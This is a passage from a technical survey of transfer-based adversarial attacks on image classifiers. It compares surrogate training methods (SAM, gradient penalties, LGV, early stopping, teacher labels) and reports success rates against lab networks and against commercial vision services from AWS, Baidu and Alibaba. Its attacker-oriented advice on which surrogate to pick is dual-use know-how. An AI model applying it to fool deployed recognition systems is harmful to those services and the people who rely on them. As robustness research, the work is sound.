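| Standard | 55.0 | 58.4 | 70.2 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 65.4 |
| SAM | 76.8 | 82.3 | 84.4 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| SAM with JR | 81.2 | 85.0 | 83.6 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 91.5 |

Zhang and colleagues claim that SAM with JR under plain PGD beats the standard surrogate under either of the stronger attacks, and it does in all 16 comparisons (four targets, two budgets, untargeted and targeted). It leads the standard surrogate with both additions by 2.6 to 20.0 points. SAM alone also leads in all 16, but by only 0.9 to 3.5 points in targeted attacks at 4/255, which is less than the error bars.

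They go further and say that a good surrogate's worst case beats a poor surrogate's upper bound. Testing two additions to the attack can't establish an upper bound, and one of the two, momentum, dates from 2018.

The table also shows how well gains from surrogate training combine with gains from the attack. Momentum helps the better surrogates at least as much as the standard one. At 4/255, it multiplies the standard surrogate's odds of success by 1.15. The same multiplier would raise SAM with JR from 81.2% to 83.2%, and the observed rate is 85.0%. Adding input diversity to momentum helps the standard surrogate further but lowers the success rate of SAM with JR. The two together multiply the standard surrogate's odds by 1.93, which would put SAM with JR at 89.3%, but the observed rate is 83.6%, compared with 85.0% for momentum alone.

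Untargeted attacks at 4/255 from a surrogate trained with SAM and JR lose about 1.5 points on three of the four targets when input diversity is added to momentum, and gain one point on the fourth. These differences are small, and input diversity still helps on three of the four targets in targeted attacks at 8/255. In the untargeted 4/255 tests, adding JR to SAM gains 3.9 to 5.2 points under plain PGD, but changes the result by only −0.8 to 0.3 points under momentum with input diversity. A likely reason is that input diversity averages out the details of the gradient that depend on exact pixel positions, and JR has already removed many of them during training. An attacker who plans to use input diversity at a small budget would get about the same result from the SAM surrogate, which takes less compute to train.

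### Fine-tuning can undo SAM

LGV ("large geometric vicinity") fine-tunes a trained surrogate at a high constant learning rate, saves the weights at intervals, and attacks all the saved networks together. Zhang and colleagues applied it to their CIFAR-10 surrogates with a learning rate of 0.05, varying both the starting surrogate and the fine-tuning recipe. "Plain SGD" means stochastic gradient descent with no augmentation or penalty. The success rates are for untargeted attacks at 4/255 against the ResNet-50.

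| Starting surrogate | No fine-tuning | LGV with plain SGD | LGV with SAM | LGV with SAM and JR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.0 | 70.7 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| SAM | 76.8 | 70.8 | 81.5 | 82.7 |
| SAM with JR | 81.2 | 73.8 | 82.5 | 83.8 |

LGV with plain SGD greatly improves transfer from a standard surrogate, but it lowers a SAM surrogate's transfer rate from 76.8% to 70.8%. It lowers transfer from both SAM and SAM with JR in all 16 comparisons, which cover four targets, two budgets, and untargeted and targeted attacks. LGV with the surrogate's own training recipe raises transfer in every case.

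Plain SGD fine-tuning removes the benefit of 200 epochs of SAM. After fine-tuning, the surrogate that began with SAM reaches 70.8%, compared with 70.7% for the one that began with standard training. On VGG-16 the figures are 57.2% and 57.1%, and on DenseNet-121 the surrogate that began with SAM is about 3 points behind.

A standard surrogate fine-tuned with SAM and JR reaches 82.0%, compared with 81.2% for a single surrogate trained with both from the start, a difference within the error bars. When fine-tuning uses both tricks, surrogates from all three starting points finish within 2 percentage points of one another. The final stage of training largely determines how well a surrogate transfers, which is the most useful result in the experiment for an attacker who can only download a standard network.

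Zhang and colleagues argue that the losses occur because SAM and JR lead to a region of weight space whose networks transfer well, and plain SGD at a high learning rate leaves that region as it reduces the training loss. That fits the results, but they tested only one learning rate, and a lower one might have stayed in the region while collecting less varied networks. They also tentatively suggest why SAM surrogates transfer so well. Theoretical work by another group treats SAM as an approximation to averaging over many networks, so attacking one SAM network may resemble attacking an ensemble. If so, an actual ensemble should help a SAM surrogate less than a standard one. LGV does add less to the SAM surrogate when the recipe stays the same (4.7 points, against 15.7 for standard training), but the SAM surrogate also started much higher.

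### Targets trained with other recipes

An attacker cannot assume that the target was trained in the standard way. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained VGG-16 targets on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, CutMix, Cutout, label smoothing or Mixup. For each target, one of the surrogates they tried was a ResNet-18 trained by the same method, here called the matched surrogate. Each cell gives the untargeted success rate, then the targeted one.

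| Target's training | Standard surrogate | Matched surrogate | SAM with JR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, budget 0.01 | 51.3 / 20.2 | 77.0 / 43.0 | 89.2 / 58.8 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.05 | 22.5 / 4.8 | 69.6 / 35.5 | 47.1 / 15.1 |
| CutMix | 79.5 / 42.4 | 54.6 / 14.2 | 97.6 / 83.6 |
| Cutout | 76.3 / 38.8 | 79.1 / 32.9 | 97.0 / 80.2 |
| Label smoothing | 72.3 / 34.6 | 46.7 / 11.9 | 96.9 / 78.0 |
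| Mixup | 69.3 / 37.5 | 54.4 / 15.8 | 94.5 / 75.1 |

Training the surrogate the same way as the target hurts transfer when the target used CutMix, label smoothing or Mixup. In untargeted attacks, the matched surrogate trails the standard one by 15 to 26 points, and SAM with JR beats both by a wide margin. A surrogate trained with Cutout does about as well as a standard one, whether the target used Cutout or standard training.

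Copying does work against adversarially trained targets. With a training budget of 0.01, the matched surrogate beats the standard one by about 26 points, though SAM with JR does better still. With a budget of 0.05, the matched surrogate beats SAM with JR by 69.6% to 47.1%, and its targeted rate is more than twice as high.

Zhang and colleagues write that the best surrogate is always SAM with IR or SAM with JR, however the target was trained. SAM with JR isn't the best on the 0.05 target, so the claim depends on SAM with IR beating 69.6% there. It might, because IR seems well suited to robust targets. On the 0.01 target, IR alone reached 91.2%, ahead of SAM with JR (89.2%) and JR alone (83.5%). But the attacker would still have to pick the right pair without knowing how the target was trained, and SAM with JR would do 22 points worse than copying the defence.

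Gradient similarity partly explains these results. Zhang and colleagues found that surrogates trained with SAM, JR or both have higher gradient similarity than the standard surrogate to all six kinds of target they measured. Most surrogates trained on altered data have lower similarity to every kind of target except their own. An attacker facing an unknown target therefore does better, on average, with unaltered training data.

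Individual similarity values track transfer less closely. The Mixup surrogate's similarity to the Mixup target is 0.160 and the standard surrogate's is 0.038, yet the standard surrogate transfers better by 15 points. The standard surrogate's similarity to the label-smoothed target is 0.014, compared with 0.141 to a standard target, but it still fools the label-smoothed target 72.3% of the time. That is close to the 71.4% rate at which it fools the standard VGG-16 at 8/255. Similarity is useful for ranking surrogates against one target, as in the earlier regressions, but a low value doesn't mean the target is hard to attack.

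### Vision transformers

Vision transformers are usually poor surrogates for attacking convolutional networks. One explanation is that existing attacks are too weak to exploit them. Zhang and colleagues proposed instead that the cause is how transformers are usually trained, with strong data augmentation, which reduced transfer in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNette experiments.

The surrogates were four pretrained ImageNet classifiers from a public library: standard and SAM versions of ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. The targets were six convolutional networks, some adversarially trained, and the perturbation budget was 16/255. Under plain PGD, adversarial examples from the SAM versions transferred better to every target. For ViT-B/16, the attack success rate rose by 11 to 32 points, including from 37.6% to 69.9% on DenseNet-121, but its SAM version was less accurate than the standard one (80.2% against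 84.5%).

The two versions differ in more than SAM. The standard transformers were pre-trained on a larger data set and then fine-tuned on ImageNet with Mixup and RandAugment, which applies random distortions to the images. The SAM versions were trained from scratch on ImageNet alone. The gain could therefore come from SAM, from dropping the augmentation or the pre-training, or from some mixture. Separating these effects would take a transformer trained from scratch without SAM, and another trained with SAM plus the usual augmentation. The comparison also used only one network per version, so it doesn't measure variation between seeds. It does show that a transformer's transferability depends heavily on how it was trained, not on its architecture alone.

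The same experiment reverses the CIFAR-10 result on whether surrogate training or a stronger attack helps more. Attacking the standard ViT-B/16 with momentum and input diversity gave 75.3% on DenseNet-121, compared with 69.9% for the SAM version with plain PGD. For both transformer sizes, the standard model with the stronger attack did better on all six targets. Weak attacks therefore seem to be a large part of the problem, which fits the rival explanation. Random resizing may be more effective on larger images than on CIFAR-10's 32×32 ones, and the larger budget may help too, but the experiment can't separate these effects.

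The combination of SAM, momentum and input diversity beat the better of its two parts on all six targets, for both ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. With ViT-B/16 it reached 95.6% on DenseNet-121. With ViT-B/32 it won by only 0.5 to 3.2 points on three of the targets.

### Commercial services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, argued that laboratory findings about transfer may not hold against deployed systems. They ran a large-scale study against the image-recognition services of major cloud platforms, covering the components of a real attack, including the surrogate's architecture and the way the attacker makes the perturbation. They found, among other things, that no surrogate architecture dominates, that "model similarity is not a well-defined concept", and that the Euclidean size of the perturbation matters more than the largest change to any pixel.

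Zhang and colleagues also dispute its conclusion that adversarial training and data augmentation "do not show strong correlations to the transfer attack". As they read it, the study leaves an attacker with only trial and error. They used the earlier study's code to send the adversarial examples from their ImageNette surrogates to Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. The table gives untargeted success rates.

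| Surrogate | AWS, 8/255 | AWS, 16/255 | Baidu, 8/255 | Baidu, 16/255 | Alibaba, 8/255 | Alibaba, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.4 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 53.8 | 18.6 | 52.2 |
| Mixup | 8.6 | 10.8 | 20.4 | 39.6 | 12.4 | 33.8 |
| CutMix | 8.0 | 10.8 | 19.4 | 35.0 | 12.4 | 29.2 |
| Adversarial training, budget 1 | 9.6 | 24.0 | 38.2 | 60.4 | 35.0 | 82.6 |
| Adversarial training, budget 5 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 22.2 | 53.4 | 15.6 | 60.0 |
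| IR | 10.4 | 23.6 | 45.8 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| JR | 9.8 | 22.6 | 46.4 | 60.6 | 48.2 | 79.6 |
| SAM | 10.2 | 16.4 | 37.2 | 59.2 | 36.2 | 68.2 |
| SAM with IR | 11.0 | 28.4 | 54.2 | 63.8 | 55.8 | 93.4 |
| SAM with JR | 11.4 | 16.2 | 45.8 | 61.2 | 48.0 | 79.0 |

On Alibaba at 16/255, the success rate ranged from 29.2% with CutMix to 93.4% with SAM and IR, compared with 52.2% for standard training. Mixup and CutMix did worse than standard training on all three services at both budgets. Adversarial training with a budget of 1 did better than standard training, but raising the budget to 5 removed most or all of the gain, again showing that a little robustness helps more than a larger amount.

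These rates have no error bars. All are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each comes from 500 images. Sampling error alone would then be about 2 points for rates near 50%. Most gaps between recipes on Alibaba and Baidu are far larger. On AWS at 8/255, all the recipes lie between 7.8% and 11.4%, and most of the differences are too small to distinguish from sampling error.

The ranking of the two combinations reverses on the commercial services. SAM with IR, which interfered on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, beats the better of SAM and IR in 11 of the 12 comparisons (untargeted and targeted). SAM with JR, which stacked almost everywhere in the laboratory, beats the better of its parts in only 5 of 12, and at 16/255 on AWS it reaches 16.2%, compared with 22.6% for JR alone. Results on ImageNette also vary between seeds, which makes this ranking fragile.

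These results refute the idea that training makes no difference on real services, but they don't necessarily contradict Mao and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues changed only the training recipe and kept the architecture (ResNet-50), data set, attack and budget fixed, so a difference in success rate can be attributed to the recipe, apart from variation between seeds. Mao and colleagues looked for a correlation across attacks that also differed in architecture and method. The effect of the recipe is harder to detect that way because it has to stand out against everything else that varies, including perturbation size, which they found to be a strong influence.

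Correlation is also a poor way to measure the effect of little robustness, because transfer success rises and then falls as the adversarial training budget grows. On Baidu at 8/255, adversarially trained surrogates succeed 38.2% of the time with the small training budget and 22.2% with the large one. These average 30.2%, almost the same as the 30.0% for standard training, so a study that pooled the two budgets would miss both the gain and the loss.

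Commercial services return their own labels, often several for one image, so researchers need a rule for deciding when an answer is wrong, and the measured success rate depends on that rule. On AWS at 8/255, the standard surrogate's targeted attacks succeed 23.0% of the time and its untargeted attacks 9.4%, although untargeted attacks usually succeed more often. Success is probably counted differently for the two rates, so they should not be compared with each other. A provider can also replace its model without notice, so a repeat of either study could test a different model under the same name.

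## Sharpness-aware optimisers against early stopping

Training a classifier for longer usually makes it more accurate, but can make it a worse surrogate for transfer attacks. In 2020, two groups reported that adversarial examples transfer better from a network saved partway through training than from the fully trained one. Early stopping is the natural baseline for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) because it reduces the computation needed for training, whereas SAM doubles it.

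### Stopping before convergence

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained surrogates of five architectures on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, saving the weights after each. They attacked every other saved network with a perturbation budget of 0.05 of the pixel range (about 13/255) and tested the images on separately trained targets. Their "fully trained" surrogate is the network saved at the epoch with the lowest validation loss, which came between epochs 80 and 89. The table gives the target's accuracy after attacks from a ResNet-18 surrogate, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

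| Target | Plain loop, fully trained | Plain loop, undertrained | With momentum, fully trained | With momentum, undertrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22.4 | 2.2 | 15.6 | 2.2 |
| SENet-18 | 24.4 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.4 | 2.8 | 18.8 | 2.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 35.4 | 5.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 21.6 | 2.1 | 15.9 | 2.2 |

Attacks from the undertrained surrogate push every target's accuracy below 10%, the level of random guessing. Miller and Vosoughi report results for the best epoch, chosen in hindsight, which slightly overstates the method's performance. But the best epoch was the same across targets for all but one of the attacks they tried, so an attacker could find it by testing on other networks of their own.

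On ImageNet the undertrained surrogate did better in 22 of 25 pairings of surrogate and target, but the gains were often smaller. The three exceptions all used MobileNetV2 as the surrogate.

Miller and Vosoughi explain the effect with curvature and gradient similarity. These are close to the two properties that Zhang and colleagues later used to compare recipes. The curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels had a local minimum at the best epoch for every architecture except MobileNetV2, the architecture that early stopping helped least. Similarity to the target's gradient jumped after epoch 30, when transfer improved, but it often stayed high while transfer got worse again. A regression on both properties, with a constant for each surrogate architecture, explains 68% of the variance in the targets' accuracy after the attack.

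Curvature may also explain why momentum helps the fully trained surrogate but barely helps the undertrained one. Momentum carries the attack past small peaks in the surrogate's loss, and a smoother network has fewer of them. Across epochs, the advantage of momentum over the plain loop had an average correlation of 0.86 with curvature. Attacks from the undertrained surrogate also leave little accuracy for momentum to remove.

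### The brittle-features explanation and a test of it

Researchers more often explain early stopping by the order in which a network learns. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, divide the patterns a classifier uses into robust and non-robust features. Both are useful for predicting the class, but only robust features remain so after a small perturbation of the image. When they trained a network on images whose robust and non-robust features pointed to different labels, it learned the robust features first, then learned the non-robust ones and partly forgot the robust ones. If robust features transfer better, a surrogate should work best before it comes to rely on non-robust ones.

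Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, tested this explanation on CIFAR-10 in two ways. They first trained ResNet-50 surrogates on two altered versions of the data set, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust ones, and used them to attack ten ordinary targets throughout training. If the order of learning explained why early stopping helps, transfer from the robust surrogate should fall during training and transfer from the non-robust one should rise. Instead, transfer from both peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and then fell, as it did with ordinary training images.

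They then reversed the arrangement, attacking from an ordinary surrogate and training the targets on the altered data. The surrogate was most effective at the same epoch against the robust target and all three non-robust ones. If it had moved from robust to brittle features after that epoch, it should have become better at fooling targets that rely on brittle features, but it became worse.

The second experiment is more informative, because a surrogate trained on almost only non-robust features can't be used to show which kind a network would learn first if it had both. Both experiments are compatible with the order of learning that Benz and colleagues observed, but they undermine the inference that this order explains why early stopping works.

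Gubri and colleagues found that the learning rate better explains when transfer peaks. Their standard schedule runs for 150 epochs and divides the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100. For each of the ten targets, transfer was highest between epochs 51 and 55. They then trained five more surrogates with a single cut at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. The peak always moved with the cut, though it was smaller for the cut at epoch 25. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without peaking. The earlier study fits this pattern, since its learning rate first dropped at epoch 30.

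Sharpness in weight space also drops abruptly right after each learning-rate cut, whether measured by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the weights or by the sum of the eigenvalues. As training continues, sharpness slowly rises again and transfer declines. Gubri and colleagues picture the weights as bouncing between the sides of a valley, moving down into it when the learning rate falls, and eventually settling into a deep, narrow hole specific to that network. If that picture is right, an optimiser that avoids narrow holes should beat early stopping and let the attacker train to the end.

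### How SAM updates the weights

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, designed SAM to find weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. For each batch of images, SAM takes the uphill step of length ρ described earlier and applies the gradient found there to the original weights θ. With η for the learning rate and λ for weight decay (a standard pull towards smaller weights), the update is:

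$$e_t = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta_t)}{\lVert \nabla L(\theta_t) \rVert_2}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\big(\nabla L(\theta_t + e_t) + \lambda\theta_t\big)$$

The radius ρ determines how narrow a valley has to be before SAM avoids it. A large radius pushes weights away from the bottom of a narrow valley but has little effect in a wide one. Suppose a single weight θ has loss ½kθ², where k is the curvature, and starts at 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay. In a narrow valley with k = 10, ordinary gradient descent moves the weight exactly to zero. SAM with ρ = 0.05 uses the gradient at 0.06 and moves it to −0.05. With ρ = 0.3, SAM uses the gradient at 0.31 and moves it to −0.30, where the loss is 0.45. In a wide valley with k = 1, the same large radius moves the weight only to −0.02, where the loss is close to zero.

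### Seven optimisers and the effect of a large radius

Gubri and colleagues compared seven training methods that reduce sharpness. All but one are SAM or variants of it.

| Method | How it seeks flat regions | Usual radius | Radius tuned for transfer | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, usual → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWA | Averages the weights SGD reached over the last quarter of training | | | |
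| SAM | Uses the gradient at a nearby point of higher loss | 0.05 | 0.3 | 95.3 → 94.6 |
| GSAM | Keeps only part of SAM's uphill gradient for the downhill step | 0.05 | 0.2 | 95.4 → 94.7 |
| ASAM | Scales SAM's neighbourhood to the size of the weights | 0.5 | 3 | 95.1 → 95.6 |
| AGSAM | Combines ASAM and GSAM | 0.5 | 4 | 95.3 → 95.9 |
| LookSAM | Computes SAM's extra gradient at one update in five | 0.05 | 0.3 | |
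| WASAM | Combines SAM with weight averaging | 0.05 | | |

Their surrogate was a ResNet-50, except in the first ImageNet comparison, which used a ResNet-18. They attacked ten targets on each data set, including two vision transformers on ImageNet. The attack was the plain loop with 50 steps and a budget of 4/255, on 1,000 images that every target classifies correctly, so errors the targets already made don't count as successes. They used separate validation targets to choose the radius on CIFAR-10 and the early-stopping epoch on both data sets, which is cleaner than tuning on the targets that appear in the results.

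At the usual radius, SAM and all its variants beat full training, early stopping and SWA on both data sets. On CIFAR-10, SAM averaged 77.3%, early stopping 67.7%, SWA 60.5% and full training 56.6%. The gaps were much smaller on ImageNet, with SAM at 18.7%, SWA at 15.2%, early stopping at 14.5% and full training at 13.3%.

Every SAM variant transferred better with a larger radius, although LookSAM gained very little. The best radius for SAM was about six times the usual one, and larger than researchers normally try when tuning for accuracy. The main text gives it as 0.3 and the appendix as 0.4. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 for the CIFAR-10 results covered earlier, so their SAM surrogate may have transferred better with a larger radius alone, though they used a different architecture.

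SAM's gain in transfer doesn't come from a more accurate surrogate. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 reaches 69.8% clean accuracy with SGD, 70.3% with SAM at the usual radius and 67.9% at the large one. On CIFAR-10, SAM with a large radius is about as accurate as SGD (94.6% against 94.5%) and transfers far better. Regularisation in general doesn't explain the gain either. When Gubri and colleagues strengthened weight decay, transfer did not improve, and the best weight decay for a ResNet-50 surrogate was the one they had used for the targets.

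### Comparison with other training methods

The table compares the large-radius optimisers with the alternatives by average success rate (per cent) at 4/255. It also gives the number of forward and backward passes each needs, relative to full training with SGD.

| Surrogate training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Cost, ImageNet | Cost, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, fully trained | 17.8 | 56.1 | 1 | 1 |
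| SGD, early stopped | 20.0 | 70.2 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| SWA | 20.8 | 60.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training, small budget | 49.7 | 62.5 | 4 | 8 |
| SAM, large radius | 48.8 | 85.5 | 2 | 2 |
| AGSAM, large radius | 53.1 | 85.7 | 2 | 2 |
| LookSAM, large radius | 34.9 | 77.5 | 1.23 | 1.22 |

The paper's headline figure for SAM's gain over early stopping, "up to 28.8 percentage points", comes from ImageNet, where SAM reaches 48.8% and early stopping 20.0%. On CIFAR-10 the difference is 15.3 points. The ImageNet gap is wider partly because early stopping improves on full training by only 2 points there, compared with 14 on CIFAR-10. Early stopping remains attractive on CIFAR-10 for an attacker short of computing power, since it gets about half of SAM's gain with a third of the computation of ordinary training.

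Adversarial training with a small budget, the little-robustness recipe, does about as well as SAM on ImageNet on average, but the two do better against different targets. SAM does better on the four ResNet-family targets and VGG-19. Adversarial training does better on DenseNet-201, both Inception networks and both vision transformers, for example 40.8% against 20.5% on Inception-V3 and 17.4% against 4.0% on ViT-B/16. The average depends on four of the ten targets being relatives of the ResNet-50 surrogate. Adversarial training is the better choice for an attacker who suspects an unrelated architecture, even though it takes twice as much compute as SAM.

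On CIFAR-10, SAM beat adversarial training on every target. The comparison slightly favours SAM, because Gubri and colleagues tuned SAM's radius for their own set-up but took the adversarial training budget (0.025) from earlier work by Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon. The 23-point gap is probably too large for this difference in tuning to explain fully.

### Which attack techniques stack with SAM

Gubri and colleagues next applied nine techniques that need no change to the initial training, first to a standard ResNet-50 and then to one trained with large-radius SAM. These are the average success rates on the ten ImageNet targets at 4/255.

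| Added technique | What it does | Standard surrogate | SAM surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.8 | 48.8 |
| Input diversity | Randomly resizes the image | 47.0 | 72.5 |
| Momentum | Accumulates gradients over steps | 26.8 | 59.6 |
| Variance tuning | Smooths the gradient using nearby images | 24.9 | 59.4 |
| Scale invariance | Uses rescaled copies of the image | 26.9 | 56.7 |
| RAP | Seeks perturbations surrounded by high loss | 26.2 | 56.2 |
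| LGV | Fine-tunes and attacks the saved networks | 53.5 | 54.7 |
| Ghost Networks | Randomly alters the network at each step | 27.8 | 52.8 |
| Skip gradient method | Favours gradients through skip connections | 29.3 | 51.5 |
| Nesterov momentum | Looks ahead along the accumulated gradient | 22.3 | 46.5 |

SAM improves on the standard surrogate in every row, the comparison the paper emphasises. Eight of the nine pairs also beat SAM alone, so most of the tricks add to its gain. Nesterov momentum slightly lowers the SAM surrogate's result, from 48.8% to 46.5%. The drop is larger at 2/255 (from 25.2% to 20.6%), but at 8/255 there is a small gain instead.

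Input diversity combines best with SAM. Alone, input diversity reaches a 47.0% success rate and SAM reaches 48.8%, so an attacker could get nearly all of SAM's benefit on ImageNet without training anything. Together they reach 72.5%. They would reach 79.6% if each multiplied the odds of success by the same factor as it does alone, so their benefits overlap somewhat, but the combination is still much better than either method alone. By contrast, on CIFAR-10's small images, input diversity gave a good surrogate little or no improvement in untargeted attacks at 4/255.

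LGV gains least from SAM. The average rises only from 53.5% to 54.7%, and the combination does worse than LGV from a standard surrogate on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16. This is weak evidence for Gubri and colleagues' claim that the two methods are complementary. In their appendix, they suggest that the methods conflict because LGV continues with ordinary SGD from weights that SAM found. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which LGV with plain SGD undid the benefit of SAM.

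### How LGV works

LGV comes from an earlier paper by an overlapping group, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022). The method starts with an ordinary trained network, which the attacker can download. In the original experiments this was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 130 epochs. The attacker trains it with SGD for 10 more epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.05, half the original training's initial rate, and saves the weights four times per epoch, producing 40 networks.

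At this learning rate the network leaves the low-loss region where its training ended. The training loss jumps from 0.95 to 3.1 in the first epochs, and the saved networks together classify 70.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the starting network. Rates between 0.01 and 0.1 work well. At a rate of 1, training becomes chaotic and the attack's success rate against a ResNet-50 target falls from 95% to 9%.

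The attack then shuffles the 40 networks and runs the usual loop, taking each step's gradient from the next network in the list and returning to the start when the list runs out. Fifty steps need fifty gradients, the same as with a single network.

Gubri and colleagues compared LGV with momentum, input diversity, Ghost Networks, the skip gradient method and several combinations of these. Every method started from the same ResNet-50 and used 50 steps, one gradient per step, the same step size and the same images, which all eight targets classify correctly. These are some of the success rates at 4/255:

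| Surrogate and attack | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG-19 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, plain loop | 45.3 | 17.5 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Input diversity with momentum | 81.2 | 49.3 | 46.7 | 19.4 |
| Skip gradient, input diversity and momentum | 80.9 | 50.9 | 56.0 | 23.6 |
| LGV, plain loop | 95.4 | 69.3 | 67.8 | 25.3 |
| LGV, input diversity and momentum | 96.9 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 45.4 |

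The abstract reports that LGV alone beats the four techniques, used singly or together, by 1.8 to 59.9 percentage points. The upper figure comes from attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, where LGV reached 71.8% on Inception-V1 and momentum alone reached 12.0%. Momentum did worse there than the plain loop (13.6%), so most of the 59.9 points is LGV's gain over using no technique at all. Against combinations of techniques, LGV leads by 1.8 to 55.4 points. In the 4/255 attacks, its lead over the best rival on each target is between 1.8 and about 19 points, which is still a clear win on seven of the eight targets.

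The comparison equalised the computation used for the attack but not for the preparation. LGV adds 10 epochs of training, under 8% of the original run, and needs the training images and storage for 40 networks. The rival techniques work on a downloaded network without further training. Gubri and colleagues also left out attacks on several independently trained networks, so the table doesn't compare LGV with an ordinary ensemble.

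Adding input diversity and momentum to LGV raises its success rate on all eight targets, by as much as 20 points on the Inception networks. Adding Ghost Networks lowers it on every target. The skip gradient method lowers it on five, including a fall from 95.4% to 86.9% on ResNet-50, and raises it on three. Gubri and colleagues suspect that these last two techniques are crude ways of varying the weights, which LGV already does directly.

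### Why flat minima might help

The LGV paper explains the method's transferability by a misalignment between surrogate and target. Suppose the target's loss, as a function of the image, has roughly the same shape as the surrogate's but is shifted by a distance s. When the attack reaches a peak of the surrogate's loss, the target's loss there is about ½ks² below its own peak, where k is the curvature at the peak. With a quarter of the curvature, this gap is a quarter as large. Plots of the loss around adversarial examples support this explanation. LGV's peaks are wider, and the loss surface of a ResNet-50 target looks like a shifted copy of LGV's.

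Flatness in weight space is not enough by itself, however. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was 558 for the starting network, 168 on average for a single LGV snapshot, and 30 for a network whose weights are the average of all 40 snapshots. The single snapshots were generally worse surrogates than the starting network, even though they were flatter. Against a ResNet-50 target, the averaged network had a success rate of 84.9%, compared with 45.3% for the starting network, and attacking the 40 snapshots in turn reached 95.4%. Much of LGV's benefit must therefore come from how its networks differ from one another. Adding random noise to the averaged weights reached only 90.2%, so the directions in which training moved the weights matter too.

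There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that sharpness is the cause. In a network with ReLU activations (which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero), we can double the weights of one layer and halve those of the next without changing any output. This leaves every adversarial example the same but changes the Hessian with respect to the weights. ASAM adjusts its neighbourhood for the scale of the weights, and its success alongside SAM suggests that raw sharpness is not the only cause.

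How flat weights improve transfer is less clear for SAM than for LGV. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, SAM often transferred better than the input penalties, although the penalties made the surrogates much smoother. Adding RAP, which searches directly for wide peaks in pixel space, raises transfer from the SAM surrogate from 48.8% to 56.2%. This hints that SAM doesn't help only by widening those peaks, because RAP should add little if it did.

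Gubri and colleagues tracked the standard surrogate's sharpness through training and compared the seven optimisers by transfer. They leave the side effects of minimising sharpness to future work. A more direct test would measure sharpness, pixel-space curvature and gradient similarity for all seven optimisers at several radii, and check which measure still predicts transfer when the other two are held equal.

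## Teacher labels combined with mixed training images

SAM and LGV change how the optimiser moves a surrogate's weights. In *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022) instead changed the training images and their labels, and designed the two changes to work together. They call their network a dark surrogate model, after "dark knowledge", an older term for the information in the probabilities that a classifier gives to the wrong classes. Its training includes Mixup and CutMix, which make a surrogate worse when the attacker keeps their ordinary labels.

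### How the training works

An ordinary training label is hard: it puts all the probability on one class. The training loss reaches its minimum only when the logit of that class is infinitely far above the others, even if the photo of a papillon also shows a pillow and a car. Yang and colleagues argue that a network trained this way learns too little about how much an image resembles the other classes, and that transferable perturbations depend on this knowledge.

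They replace the hard label with a soft one from a teacher, a network that has already had standard training on the same classes. The attacker can download the teacher. The surrogate starts from random weights. For each image in a batch, the attacker applies Cutout, Mixup or CutMix, runs the altered image x̃ through the teacher, and trains the surrogate to output the same probabilities:

$$\theta_d = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(\tilde{x};\theta_0)),\ \mathrm{softmax}(f(\tilde{x};\theta))\big), \qquad \mathrm{CE}(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

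Here θ₀ stands for the teacher's weights, which stay fixed, and θ for the surrogate's. The true label does not appear in the formula.

The training images are mixed because a teacher puts nearly all the probability on one class for images it has trained on. Yang and colleagues recorded a ResNet-18 teacher's highest class probability for each CIFAR-10 training image, and the distribution was close to that of hard labels. After CutMix, about 40% of the images got clearly softer labels.

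Suppose CutMix covers 30% of a dog photo with a patch from a cat photo, and the patch contains only carpet. The ordinary CutMix label is 70% dog and 30% cat, because it depends only on area. A teacher might output 93% dog, 1% cat and 6% fox. If the surrogate's output already matches the teacher's, training on the teacher's label doesn't change it, while training on the ordinary label pushes it to raise its cat score on carpet.

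### What each part contributes

On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues trained surrogates of three architectures, each with a teacher of the same architecture. They used each surrogate to attack the standard networks of the other two architectures on 1,000 test images, with a single gradient step and a budget of 16/255. The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent.

| Surrogate → target | Hard labels | Teacher labels | Teacher labels with CutMix |
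|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → DenseNet-121 | 73.0 | 74.1 | 90.7 |
| ResNet-18 → MobileNetV2 | 70.0 | 68.2 | 87.8 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-18 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 72.2 |
| DenseNet-121 → MobileNetV2 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 88.4 |
| MobileNetV2 → ResNet-18 | 38.2 | 41.3 | 64.2 |
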